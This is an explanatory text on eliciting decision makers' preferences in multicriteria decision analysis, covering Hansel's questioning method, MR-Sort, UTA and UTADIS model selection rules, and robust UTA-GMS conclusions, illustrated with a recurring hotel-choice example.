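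Hansel's method dates from 1966 and comes from the study of monotone Boolean functions, which are mathematically the same thing as families of sufficient coalitions. In the worst case it needs

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1)

questions for n criteria, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k criteria out of n and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. No method can guarantee fewer. Take four criteria and a traveller who accepts a hotel if it passes on at least three. The analyst has to establish that each of the four groups of three is sufficient and that each of the six pairs is not. None of these ten answers follows from the other nine, so ten questions are unavoidable.

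Hansel showed that this number is also always enough. The method divides the coalitions into chains, in which each coalition has one criterion more than the one before, and starts with the shortest chains. With three criteria, the chains are:

- commute; commute and comfort
- comfort; comfort and price
- the empty coalition; price; price and commute; all three

The two short chains take at most two questions each, and their answers leave at most two questions to ask in the long one. Suppose commute alone is insufficient, while comfort and price together are sufficient. The empty coalition must then be insufficient and the full set sufficient, which leaves only price alone and price with commute to ask about. If commute alone is sufficient, so is commute with price, and at most two coalitions remain. The total is therefore at most six. In larger problems, too, the shorter chains leave at most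 two questions in each longer one.

The graph walk comes with no such guarantee, and it sometimes takes 11 questions for four criteria and 22 for five.

Ersek Uyanık also looked for the question trees with the lowest possible average number of questions, and worked them out by hand for up to four criteria. With four, the best first question is about any pair of criteria, because it splits the 168 families into two groups of 84. One optimal tree then asks about the other two criteria, whatever the first answer was. It needs six to ten questions, and needs ten for only 4 of the 168 families, compared with 18 for Hansel's method. On average, though, it saves only a quarter of a question over Hansel's method.

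Better questioning can't help much with six criteria either, because no method can average fewer than 22.9 questions and Hansel's averages 25.2. Ersek Uyanık regards the worst case of 35 questions as close to the limit of a decision maker's patience. With ten criteria, the worst case rises to 462. To ask fewer questions, the analyst has to rule out most of the families in some other way.

### Ordering and grouping the criteria

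Suppose the traveller tells us that commute matters at least as much as price. In this model, that means a sufficient coalition stays sufficient when commute replaces price. In the worked example, the yes to comfort and price would have implied a yes to comfort and commute, so the fourth question would have been unnecessary.

Knowing the complete order of importance of the criteria reduces the number of possible families from 20 to 10 for three criteria, from 168 to 27 for four, and from 7,581 to 118 for five. With three criteria, the graph walk then averages 3.8 questions instead of 4.65. In an example with ten ordered criteria, Ersek Uyanık's program identified the family in seven questions. The rule in that example was very strict, with minimal sufficient coalitions of eight and nine criteria. A more lenient decision maker might have to answer more questions.

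Hansel's chains don't use information about the importance of the criteria, so the method can lose its advantage when that information is available. In an example with four criteria ordered by importance, Ersek Uyanık and Pirlot needed eight questions with Hansel's method and five with a walk through a graph that included the order.

Asking a traveller "which matters more?" is risky for the reasons we saw with additive models, but here the answer has a definite meaning that the analyst can check by asking about particular hotels. If the traveller accepts (10, 0, 10) but rejects (10, 10, 0), commute can't matter at least as much as price.

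Starting with general questions can also save questions. The interviewer can ask whether a hotel is acceptable if it falls short on only one criterion, whether it can be acceptable if it passes on fewer than half of them, and whether any criterion is indispensable. If one of six criteria is indispensable, every coalition without it is insufficient, and the worst case drops from 35 questions to 20, the same as for five criteria. The first two questions may be less useful. Even if the traveller answers yes to the first and no to the second, the rule could still be "at least four out of six", which takes all 35 questions to confirm. Ersek Uyanık also expects many people to answer such questions with "it depends". The thesis uses the example of sorting cars into good and bad to show how the rigorous procedures can still guide an interview too short to follow them in full.

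Grouping the criteria saves more questions. In work on detecting breast cancer, Kovalerchuk and colleagues arranged 11 criteria in two levels, so that each group produced one verdict and a second rule combined the verdicts. With nine criteria in three groups of three, each group takes at most six questions, and so does the rule that combines them, for a total of at most 24 instead of 252. This works only if the decision maker can judge each group separately and the final decision depends only on the groups' verdicts.

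### Assuming weights and a majority threshold

The most common shortcut is to assume that the criteria have weights that can be added. In MR-Sort (majority rule sorting), each criterion i has a weight wi, and a coalition is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least a majority threshold λ. With six criteria, six weights and one threshold replace a list of up to 20 minimal sufficient coalitions.

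Weights let the analyst infer answers that the general model leaves open. Take a committee that looks at students' marks in French, English, maths and physics. Suppose French with maths is sufficient, English with physics is sufficient, and French with English is not. Then

(wF + wM) + (wE + wP) ≥ 2λ and wF + wE < λ,

so wM + wP must be greater than λ. The analyst can conclude without asking that maths and physics are sufficient.

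But perhaps the committee's rule is that a student must pass at least one language and at least one science. This rule, an example from Ersek Uyanık, agrees with all three answers. MR-Sort would then pass a student who failed both languages, but the committee would not. No weights can represent the rule, because French and English partly replace each other, as do maths and physics. An order of importance would also fail, because physics adds more than English to a student who has passed French, but less to one who has passed maths.

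Rules that weights can't represent soon become the majority. Ersek Uyanık tested every family for up to six criteria.

| Criteria | Families that weights can represent | Share of all families |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 150 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 3,287 | 43.4% |
| 6 | 244,158 | 3.1% |

If families that differ only in the names of the criteria count once, the share for six criteria is 6.8%, which is hardly better.

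If the aim is still to identify the family exactly, assuming weights saves few questions relative to the generality it gives up. With six criteria, the assumption excludes 97% of the families, but the lower limit on the average number of questions falls only from 22.9 to 17.9, because each halving of the candidates lowers it by one.

These percentages probably make MR-Sort look worse than it is. They count every family equally, although a committee may be much more likely to use a simple majority than an intricate combination of six criteria. They also count a family as lost even if weights would misjudge only a few coalitions. Ersek Uyanık cites work by Sobrie and colleagues showing that MR-Sort models approximate the more general ones well. A good approximation may be enough for choosing a hotel, but perhaps less so for deciding whether a student passes.

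As a compromise, the analyst can add a bonus or a penalty for pairs of criteria. For the committee, each subject can have a weight of 1/6, each pair of a language and a science a bonus of 1/12, and the threshold can be 5/12. French and maths then reach 5/12, but French and English only 4/12. A model with such pair terms can represent every family for up to five criteria and 98% of those for six, but it needs more parameters (20 for six criteria, in addition to the threshold).

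According to Ersek Uyanık, nobody had proposed a direct questioning method for MR-Sort, although *Interactive Elicitation of a Majority Rule Sorting Model with Maximum Margin Optimization* (Nefla, Ozturk and colleagues, 2019) had presented an interactive one. Most analysts learn the weights and thresholds from examples that the decision maker has already sorted. When complete questioning gets stuck, Ersek Uyanık and Pirlot similarly suggest computing weights, with pair terms if necessary, that fit the answers so far. This gives a usable model after ten or fifteen questions, but other models may also fit the answers.

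## Learning one model from a few statements

A traveller can often tell at once which of two real hotels to book, even if they would struggle to name the exact commute that would make the two equally good. Partial elicitation relies on such judgements. The decision maker compares or sorts a few reference options, and the analyst computes a model that reproduces these judgements and applies it to the other options. Mousseau (2008), in *Preference elicitation for MCDA*, calls this disaggregation, because the analyst starts from overall preferences and works back to the criteria. Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to ask anything. Miebs (2023), in *Computer-aided decision support methods resistant to imperfections of learning data*, points out that people have often made such decisions by hand, so examples already exist.

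The classic method is UTA (from the French *utilités additives*), which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982. It finds an additive value model by linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

### The linear program

The analyst divides the scale of each criterion into equal sub-intervals and assumes that the marginal value function is a straight line within each. The values at the breakpoints then determine the whole function. If x lies between neighbouring breakpoints b and b′,

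ui(x) = ui(b) + (x − b)/(b′ − b) · [ui(b′) − ui(b)].

The total value U(a) of any option is therefore a weighted sum of unknown breakpoint values. Since the statements may contradict each other or the model, each reference option a also gets two non-negative error terms, σ⁺(a) and σ⁻(a), which can raise or lower its value. (The 1982 version had only one error term per option.) The program minimises

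the sum of σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a) over all reference options,

subject to these constraints:

- For each statement that a is better than b, U(a) + σ⁺(a) − σ⁻(a) must exceed U(b) + σ⁺(b) − σ⁻(b) by at least a small margin δ. If a and b are equally good, the two sides must be equal.
- No marginal value function may decrease from one breakpoint to the next.
- The worst score on each criterion is worth 0, and the best scores on all criteria are worth 1 in total.

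For the hotels, suppose each scale from 0 to 10 has one intermediate breakpoint, at 5. Let c1 be the value that comfort gains between scores 0 and 5, and c2 the value it gains between 5 and 10, with m1 and m2 for commute and p1 and p2 for price. The statement "P over Q", in the sense of at least as good, becomes

0.2c1 + 0.6c2 − 0.4m1 − 0.4m2 − 0.2p2 ≥ 0.

The unknown p1 drops out because both hotels score at least 5 on price.

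Suppose the traveller strictly prefers R to P and P to Q, an order no weighted sum can reproduce. If the analyst still uses a weighted sum and requires a margin of 0.4 points on the 0–10 scale, the smallest possible total error is 0.6, and the program returns the weights (0.55, 0.45, 0). P then scores 5.75, R 5.55 and Q 5.35, so the model reproduces the second preference but reverses the first. Adding a breakpoint at 5 on each scale reduces the error to zero, because nonlinear value functions can reproduce this order, as we saw earlier.

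### Why so many models fit equally well

When the statements are consistent with the model, the smallest total error is zero, and every compatible model reaches it. After "P over Q" alone, the compatible models include the whole triangle of weights from the first section. Breakpoints add freedom, because the six value gains above can vary in five independent ways, compared with two for the weights. With nine criteria and five sub-intervals each, 44 numbers are free, and a few comparisons can't determine them. Even when the smallest error is positive, several solutions can share it, since a linear objective may be constant along an edge or face of the set of possible solutions.

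A solver that stops at the first solution it finds therefore makes an arbitrary choice. The widely used simplex algorithm stops at corners, and every corner of the hotel triangle gives at least one criterion zero weight. At (1, 0, 0), P comes first and S last, but at (0.2, 0, 0.8), S comes first with 7.8 points, ahead of P and Q with 5.6 each.

As the first section showed, different weights inside the triangle can rank P and S differently too. *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices* (2021) describes a recommendation based on only one compatible model as "arbitrary to some extent". How arbitrary it is depends on the rule for selecting the model and on how many other compatible models would lead to a different recommendation.

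### Selection rules on the hotels

*Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek, 2022) reviews sixteen selection rules for sorting problems, many of which have counterparts for ranking. The table applies the main ideas to the hotels, using a weighted sum and the single statement "P over Q". The slack of a constraint is the amount by which a model satisfies it, and an equals sign marks a tie.

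| Rule | What the analyst computes | Weights (comfort, commute, price) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | Maximise δ, where U(a) − U(b) ≥ δ for every statement "a over b" | (1, 0, 0) | P, R, Q, S |
| Closest to equal weights | Minimise w1² + w2² + w3² | (0.38, 0.30, 0.33) | S, P = Q, R |
| Chebyshev centre | Maximise r, the distance to the nearest edge of the compatible set | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | P, Q = R, S |
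| Analytic centre | Maximise the sum of log(slack) over all constraints | (0.63, 0.16, 0.22) | P, R, Q, S |
| Average | Take the mean of all compatible models, or of a large uniform sample | (0.57, 0.17, 0.27) | P, Q, S, R |
| Representative function | Maximise the smallest U(a) − U(b) among pairs on which all compatible models agree | (0.67, 0, 0.33) | P, S, Q = R |

Six reasonable rules give five different rankings from the same answer. Most rank P first because it wins in about 82% of the triangle by area. The other places are much less certain. R beats S in only 52% of the triangle, so almost any change in the rule can reverse their order.

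### What each rule assumes

According to Miebs, UTA methods commonly maximize the margin. This makes the traveller's preference for P over Q as strong as the model allows. P is better than Q only on comfort, so comfort gets all the weight, even though the traveller may have found P only slightly better overall.

With more flexible functions, the rule may not select a single model. If each scale has five sub-intervals, the difference between P and Q reaches its maximum of 1 whenever comfort has a value of 0 up to score 4 and 1 from score 8. R has a comfort score of 6, so it can tie with P, tie with Q or fall anywhere in between.

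Choosing the weights closest to equal does the opposite. Equal weights would put Q ahead of P, so the rule shifts them just enough for P and Q to tie. It assumes that all criteria matter equally unless a statement implies otherwise, and that the stated preference is as weak as possible. With these weights, S wins by a hundredth of a point. A closely related rule makes the smallest weight as large as possible, which gives (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) and puts P and Q jointly ahead of S. Both rules also depend on how the analyst lists the criteria. If commute were split into daytime and evening criteria, its combined starting weight would rise from a third to a half.

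The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest circle that fits in the triangle, or of the largest ball if there are more parameters. It stays away from the extremes, but choosing it assumes that distances between weight vectors are meaningful. The (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the table comes from measuring distances within the triangle's plane, where the weights always sum to 1. If the analyst measures them as though each weight could vary independently, the centre moves to about (0.57, 0.21, 0.21), and Q beats R instead of tying with it.

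The analytic centre also avoids the edges, because the logarithm of a slack falls towards minus infinity as the slack approaches zero. But it depends on every constraint, including those that follow from the others. In the hotel triangle, comfort always has a weight of at least 0.2, so the requirement that its weight be non-negative is redundant. Without that requirement, the analytic centre coincides with the average, and the ranking changes from P, R, Q, S to P, Q, S, R. The model would also change if the traveller repeated a statement and the analyst entered it twice.

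Averaging assumes that all compatible weight vectors are equally plausible. Even if they are, the average can rank two alternatives differently from most of the models averaged. Here it ranks S above R, although slightly more than half of the weight vectors in the triangle rank R above S.

Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos used an average that takes less computation. They found the models that maximise and minimise the weight of each criterion in turn, and took the mean of those models. For the hotels, the mean depends on which models the solver returns, because every model on one edge of the triangle gives commute its minimum weight of zero, and every model on another edge does the same for price. As a result, S can come second or last.

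Another group of rules looks for the simplest marginal value functions. The analyst minimises φ, where

|slope in one sub-interval − slope in the next| ≤ φ

for all neighbouring sub-intervals. This prefers straight lines, on the principle that a simpler explanation is more likely to be right. Every weighted sum has φ = 0, so for the hotels the rule leads back to the triangle and leaves the choice there open. The assumption can also be wrong. The traveller who answered the standard sequence valued a minute more when the hotel was already close, and a straight line would have hidden this. Straightness also depends on how the analyst measures the criterion, since a function that is straight in minutes is curved in the logarithm of minutes.

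The representative function is one model chosen to emphasise the robust conclusions, which all the compatible models share. All weights in the triangle put P at least as high as Q and R, so the rule makes the smaller of P's leads over Q and R as large as possible. In the sorting version that Wójcik and colleagues describe, the analyst then minimises the value differences between options that every compatible model puts in the same class.

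Its weakness is that its results depend on which options are listed. With all four hotels, S beats Q by 5.0 points to 4.67. If R is fully booked and removed from the list, only the difference between P and Q is left to maximise, so the weights become (1, 0, 0) and Q beats S by 4 points to 3. The order of Q and S reverses even though the traveller's preferences haven't changed and R isn't part of the comparison.

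### Thirty cities and sixteen rules

Since the rules can disagree so easily, researchers have tested which ones recover a known set of preferences. Most of these tests use UTADIS, the sorting version of UTA. The decision maker assigns some reference options to ordered classes, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", and the linear program finds value functions and thresholds that reproduce the assignments. An option belongs to a class if its total value lies between the thresholds for that class. (Analysts can also learn noncompensatory sorting models from examples, for instance with SAT solvers, which are programs for logic problems.)

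Wójcik and colleagues give an example with 30 European cities scored on carbon dioxide emissions, energy, water, and waste and land use. They simulated a decision maker by drawing a random additive model and using it to sort the cities into three classes. They then gave each selection rule the classes of nine cities and tested how well it predicted those of the other 21.

For twelve of the 21 cities, all sixteen rules gave the correct classification. The models they produced differed much more than their classifications did. The simulated decision maker gave water management 38% of the weight and emissions 7%. The largest-margin rule gave water 71% and emissions nothing, and it misclassified five cities. A rule based on how often one city beat another in sampled compatible models gave almost all the weight to waste and land use, but misclassified only one city. Good predictions are therefore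 weak evidence that the weights are right, which matters if the analyst intends to show those weights to the decision maker.

The majority of compatible models can misclassify an alternative. About 94% of them put Paris in the top class and 88% put Madrid there, but the simulated decision maker had put both cities in the middle class. The average of the sampled models also got both wrong. A decision maker's preferences can lie anywhere in the compatible set, including close to its edge.

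### Agreement with simulated decision makers

Doumpos, Zopounidis and Galariotis compared single selected models with the full compatible set in *Inferring robust decision models in multicriteria classification problems*, also on artificial data. Wójcik and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment on 19,200 simulated problems with two to five classes, three to nine criteria, and marginal value functions made of one, three or five straight pieces. The simulated decision maker supplied three, five, seven or ten examples per class, and each model then classified ten new options per class. The table shows the percentage of options that the model and the simulated decision maker put in the same class, for nine of the sixteen rules.

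| Rule | All problems | 3 examples per class | 10 examples per class | Straight lines | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | 83.1 | 77.1 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| Average of sampled models | 81.3 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
| Most frequent classes | 81.2 | 74.4 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 77.3 |
| Chebyshev centre | 81.0 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Largest margin | 79.0 | 70.7 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 75.1 |
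| Average of extreme models | 77.0 | 67.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| Representative function | 72.9 | 64.0 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Straightest functions | 71.0 | 61.1 | 78.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Lowest total value for the examples | 67.5 | 58.6 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 64.7 |

The "most frequent classes" rule samples 10,000 compatible models and records the share of them that place each option in each class. It then looks for the compatible model whose assignments have the largest product of these shares. The straightest-functions rule has no result for straight lines, because they are all equally straight.

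The overall results of the four best rules differ by only about two percentage points, but the analytic centre and the worst rule differ by almost 16. The choice of rule matters most when the analyst has few examples. The analytic centre beats the largest margin by 6.4 points with three examples per class but by only 2.4 with ten, because more examples narrow the set of models to choose from.

More flexible models are harder to learn from the same number of examples. With the analytic centre, agreement falls from 87.0% for straight lines to 80.6% for functions with five pieces, and from 87.9% with three criteria to 79.0% with nine. With the average of extreme models, agreement falls more as functions become more flexible, because this method controls only the total weight of each criterion, which determines a straight line completely but only loosely constrains the middle of a curve.

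The representative function does poorly even though it uses more information than the largest margin. Wójcik and colleagues explain that all compatible models often agree on too few conclusions to guide the choice. Rules that also consider how often the models agree have more information to use.

In this experiment, broad support among the compatible models could be a misleading sign of accuracy. With straight lines, the "most frequent classes" rule made assignments that 88% of the compatible models supported on average, and it agreed with the simulated decision maker 87% of the time. With five pieces, support rose to 91% but agreement with the decision maker fell to 77%. If the simulated decision makers had been spread evenly over the compatible sets, the two figures should have stayed close together. The decision makers were probably not spread evenly, and there is no reason to expect real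 people to be. A figure such as "91% of compatible models agree" therefore depends on how the models were sampled as well as on the traveller's preferences.

The test is also easy in some respects, because the simulated decision makers never contradicted themselves and each problem used a model from the same family as their preferences. With ten examples per class, the best rule still misclassified about one option in eight. But the test may understate how well the straightest functions perform, since the simulated value functions had random bends and real people's may be smoother.

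*Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures* (2022) compared 35 ways to reach a single recommendation from a few pairwise comparisons. Some selected one model, while others used all the models compatible with the comparisons. The most successful ranking procedures emphasised the relations or positions that occurred most often across the compatible models. For picking one winner, counting how often each option came near the top helped. Using such frequencies also worked well for sorting.

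No level of flexibility is best for every purpose. Wójcik (2024), in *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods*, found a trade-off between a model's expressiveness (the range of preferences it can represent) and the robustness of its recommendations. In the hotel example, adding a breakpoint let the model represent the order R, P, Q, but it also enlarged the set of models the analyst would have to choose from after "P over Q" alone.

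### Squared or absolute errors

The rules so far choose among models that fit the examples equally well. The analyst's choice of how to measure fit also affects the model. UTADIS measures how far each reference option falls short of its assigned class, usually with a margin, and minimises the sum of these shortfalls. In *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of squaring the shortfalls before adding them up.

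The traveller prefers R to P and P to Q, and the model is again a weighted sum with a margin of 0.4. Minimising the sum of absolute shortfalls satisfies the second statement and leaves the first short by 0.6. Minimising the sum of squares gives the weights (0.52, 0.48, 0), with shortfalls of 0.48 and 0.24. Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones, so it spreads the error across both statements.

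Zhou and colleagues tested squaring on data from the QS university rankings, with five criteria and four categories, and on other published data sets and simulations. With 20 reference universities, squaring improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average. In simulations without labelling errors, the gain was up to about 2.8 points and shrank as the number of examples grew. On four published data sets of human judgements, squaring brought no apparent improvement.

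But when 10% of the examples were mislabelled by two or more categories, squaring the shortfalls lowered accuracy by up to 9.2 points, because the model adjusts to fit the worst mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also tried a compromise that squares small shortfalls but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. Its accuracy came within one point of squaring when the labels were correct, and within 0.4 points of ordinary UTADIS under the mislabelling in the main simulation.

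Some of the gain comes from selecting a different model rather than from squaring itself. In this study, the squared version included a small extra penalty that singles out one solution, whereas ordinary UTADIS may have infinitely many. When Zhou and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to the absolute version, accuracy came close to the best results, though generally only with the smallest sets of examples. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, it selects the best-fitting model whose value gains and category widths are closest to equal, much like the rule that put S first among the hotels. Choosing the Chebyshev centre, which involves no squaring, also matched the squared version on the QS data and in simulations where an additive model could represent the true rule.

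Wójcik and colleagues found that the analytic centre was the most accurate rule, but Zhou and colleagues found that it performed poorly with the smallest reference sets when they did not tune it. Zhou and colleagues see no obvious reason for the difference, but suggest that how they defined the centres may account for part of it. This is plausible, because one redundant constraint changed the order of the last three hotels in the example. An analyst who reads that "the centre" predicts well therefore needs to know which centre the researchers used and how they computed it.

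The proportional odds model, a statistical method, did better than either loss function. It uses an option's total value to estimate its probability of falling in each category, and the analyst chooses the parameters that make the observed examples most likely. After tuning, it was significantly more accurate than squaring in 31 of 41 comparisons and significantly less accurate in one. Without tuning, the two methods performed similarly when the labels were correct.

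None of the study's data sets had reference examples from a real decision maker. The results are therefore better evidence about recovering a rule from a sample of its outputs than about helping someone who is still working out what they want.

### The case for learning one model

A learned model always gives an answer, and it needs only a few easy judgements. In the experiments, a central model based on three examples per class classified about three-quarters of the new options correctly. That may be good enough if mistakes do little harm, as when a website sorts hundreds of hotels for a traveller who will look at the first ten anyway. Making 20 more judgements could be more trouble for the traveller than the better ranking would be worth.

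People can also inspect a single model. Wójcik and colleagues report that some users struggle to understand robust results and an infinite set of compatible models. From one model, they can see how value rises with each score, how much each criterion counts, and how close an option is to the next class. An analyst who only needs a recommendation can avoid choosing a model, for instance by using minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. But the traveller then has no single set of curves to examine.

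The selection rule accounts for part of what those curves show. A traveller who sees the weights (1, 0, 0) will probably object that price matters too, which gives the analyst a new statement to use. The traveller may not comment on the more moderate weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although "P over Q" supports them no better. An arbitrary choice can therefore be harder to notice in a plausible model than in an absurd one.

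Mousseau describes UTA as one of the constructive learning methods, which are designed to help decision makers develop their preferences during the process. Decision makers can test hypotheses, proceed by trial and error, and change earlier answers. The first learned model is then provisional, and the analyst could show the traveller two compatible models that rank different hotels first. The traveller would then at least know that the choice between P and S is still open.

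## Accepting only what every compatible model implies

Every rule for selecting a single model ranks P and S, although nothing the traveller has said determines their order. Robust elicitation keeps every compatible model and leaves such pairs unranked.

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, turned this idea into a ranking method called UTA-GMS. It uses the same additive value model and the same kind of statements as UTA, but it draws two sorts of conclusion from all the compatible value functions at once:

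- a is necessarily at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every compatible value function U.
- a is possibly at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one compatible U.

In *Multiple Criteria Ranking and Choice with All Compatible Minimal Cover Sets*, Kadziński, Słowiński and Greco trace similar tests back to the 1980s.

Necessary preferences have a guarantee that no selection rule can offer. If the traveller's statements are correct and some model in the family represents the traveller's preferences, that model is in the compatible set, so any conclusion that holds for every model in the set also holds for the traveller.

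### Testing a pair of hotels

The analyst doesn't have to go through the compatible models one by one. A linear program can find the one that is least favourable to a:

minimise U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set.

If the minimum is zero or more, a is necessarily at least as good as b. If it is negative, at least one compatible model ranks b above a. Maximising the same difference tests whether a is possibly at least as good as b.

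With a weighted sum, U(a) − U(b) is linear in the weights, so its minimum over a triangle always occurs at a corner. Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, prove a similar result for a larger family of models in which criteria can interact. Checking the extreme points of the compatible set yields every valid conclusion and no wrong ones.

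After "P over Q", three corners are enough to test all six pairs of hotels.

| Difference | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(P) − U(Q) | 0 | 4 | 0 | P necessarily at least as good |
| U(P) − U(R) | 2.8 | 2 | 0 | P necessarily at least as good |
| U(P) − U(S) | −2.2 | 5 | 1.5 | open |
| U(Q) − U(R) | 2.8 | −2 | 0 | open |
| U(Q) − U(S) | −2.2 | 1 | 1.5 | open |
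| U(R) − U(S) | −5 | 3 | 1.5 | open |

The first row repeats what the traveller said. The second adds that P is at least as good as R, although R has the better commute and nobody asked about R. A later section derives this result from the traveller's statement. P and R tie at the third corner of the triangle, and P is better everywhere else in it.

The other four pairs stay open. S comes first at one corner and P at another, so either could be the best hotel. The six selection rules in the previous section all ranked P at least as high as Q and R, as they had to, but their rankings differed on each of the four open pairs.

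### How conclusions accumulate

Before the traveller says anything, the necessary relation is the same as dominance. It still includes dominance afterwards, because no compatible value function gives a lower value to a better score. It is also transitive, because if every model ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then every model ranks a at least as high as c. But it can be incomplete, as the table shows.

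A new statement can only remove models from the compatible set. A preference that held in every model still holds in those that remain, so the analyst never has to withdraw a necessary preference as long as the statements stay consistent with the family of models. Possible preferences can only disappear. Greco and colleagues point out that the necessary and possible relations converge as statements accumulate. If only one model remains, the two relations are identical and the ranking is complete.

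Suppose the traveller also says they prefer Q to S. P was already at least as good as Q, so P must also be at least as good as S. This one answer therefore settles two pairs, and only the comparisons of R with Q and S are still open.

The possible relation, however, covers every pair but need not be transitive, as Mousseau notes in *Preference elicitation for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*. If the traveller's single statement "P over Q" meant that P is strictly better, then Q may be as good as S, and S may be as good as P, but Q can't be as good as P. The weights that favour Q over S differ from those that favour S over P.

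So far we have assumed a weighted sum. UTA-GMS is more general than both this and the original UTA, because it allows any marginal value functions that do not decrease. The linear program can still handle them, because it only needs the value of each score that some hotel has, such as comfort scores of 3, 4, 6 and 8, and a constraint that higher scores are never worth less.

With this larger family, P is no longer necessarily at least as good as R. The first section gave an additive model with nonlinear functions that ranks R above P and P above Q. This model is compatible because it agrees with the traveller's answer, "P over Q". The earlier conclusion about R therefore depended on assuming a weighted sum as well as on that answer.

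The traveller can recover some precision by also comparing how strongly they prefer one hotel to another. GRIP, an extension of UTA-GMS that Mousseau describes, accepts statements such as "I prefer P to Q at least as much as I prefer S to R". This becomes the linear constraint U(P) − U(Q) ≥ U(S) − U(R), so the test for a pair stays the same. But such statements can be harder to make because the traveller has to judge how large an improvement feels.

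### Necessary and possible assignments

In sorting, a hotel's possible assignments are the classes that at least one compatible model assigns it to. If there is only one, that assignment is necessary. To test whether a class is possible, the analyst adds that assignment to the decision maker's statements and checks whether any model fits them all.

The traveller accepts a hotel if it passes on a strong enough coalition of criteria. In this example, the analyst knows the thresholds, 6 for comfort and 5 for commute and price, but not which coalitions are sufficient. The traveller says that P is acceptable and Q is not. P passes on comfort and price, so those two criteria are sufficient together. Q passes on only commute and price, so that coalition is insufficient, and S, which passes on the same two criteria, is necessarily unacceptable. R passes on comfort and commute. The traveller's answers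 don't determine whether that coalition is sufficient, so R could be acceptable or unacceptable.

If the analyst doesn't know the thresholds either, the assignment of S becomes uncertain again. A rule that accepts any hotel with a comfort score of at least 8 or a price score of at least 9 fits both statements and accepts S.

This caution would have helped in the previous section, where most of the compatible models put Paris in the wrong class. An analyst using the robust approach would have left Paris unassigned, because the models did not all put it in the same class. But the analyst would also leave open many assignments that are correct in most of the models.

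### Unanimity and incomplete preferences

Economists arrived at the same construction from the opposite direction. The standard theory of expected utility assumes that people can compare any two lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped this assumption and kept the other standard axioms. Under a technical condition that any finite list of prizes satisfies, they proved that there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

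lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in 𝒰,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. A preference exists only where the utility functions are unanimous. If 𝒰 contains a single function, the preferences are complete.

Different sets can represent the same preferences only if their differences don't affect unanimity. In the hotel example, the three corners of the triangle represent the same necessary relation as the whole triangle, because every other weight vector is a weighted average of the corners.

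In UTA-GMS, the analyst starts with a few statements, works out the set of functions and derives the relation from it. The theorem starts with a relation that may have real gaps and derives a set of functions. The result looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it why a pair such as P and S is open. The traveller may prefer one hotel and not have told us, or may have thought about both and still have no preference to report.

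Cailloux and Destercke think both interpretations can be legitimate, depending on the setting. They define a preference as an attraction to one option that lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. Under this definition, there is good evidence that people's preferences have real gaps. People who face the same choice repeatedly do not always choose the same option. In a well-known experiment, people's choice between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people depended on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths.

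A defender of complete preferences can treat the first finding as random noise around a stable order. Noise explains the second less convincingly, because the description shifts preferences in a predictable direction. Completeness may still hold if preferences are defined more narrowly, as choices under one fixed presentation. That definition may suit a laboratory, but travellers see hotels described in many ways.

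The analyst can conclude more if the traveller can compare every pair of hotels. Suppose the traveller says that no hotel on the list is better than P. If every pair is comparable, P must be at least as good as S. If some pairs are not, the analyst learns only that S is not better than P, and the traveller may have no reason to choose either over the other.

UTA-GMS follows the first interpretation, because every value function ranks all the options. Under a weighted sum, "P over Q" implies "P over R" even for a traveller who considers P and R incomparable. An analyst who wants to allow for real incomparability needs a different family of models. In one such model, a hotel counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and is not five or more points worse on the third. S does better than P on commute and price but is five points worse on comfort,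 so it is not at least as good as P. P is not at least as good as S either, because it does better only on comfort. No further question can change this, because the model has no unknown parameters left.

To find out which situation applies, the analyst can let the traveller answer "I can't compare them". Cailloux and Destercke also mention Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to treat two options as incomparable if a person would pay a small amount to postpone the choice. Such tests are worthwhile when the analyst is about to ask many more questions about one pair. With a committee, a third possible explanation is that each member has a complete ranking but the members disagree about the pair.

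### Measuring indecisiveness

The simplest measure of indecisiveness is the share of pairs left undecided. The table shows how many of the six pairs among the four hotels are undecided under each of two families of models.

| Statements | Weighted sum | Any non-decreasing value functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| P over Q | 4 | 5 |
| P over Q, Q over S | 2 | 3 |

More preference statements settle more pairs, and a more flexible family of models leaves more pairs open. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, prove both effects for one family, described below. They also show that enlarging the family can remove a conclusion but never reverse it, because the larger compatible set still contains all the models that supported the conclusion.

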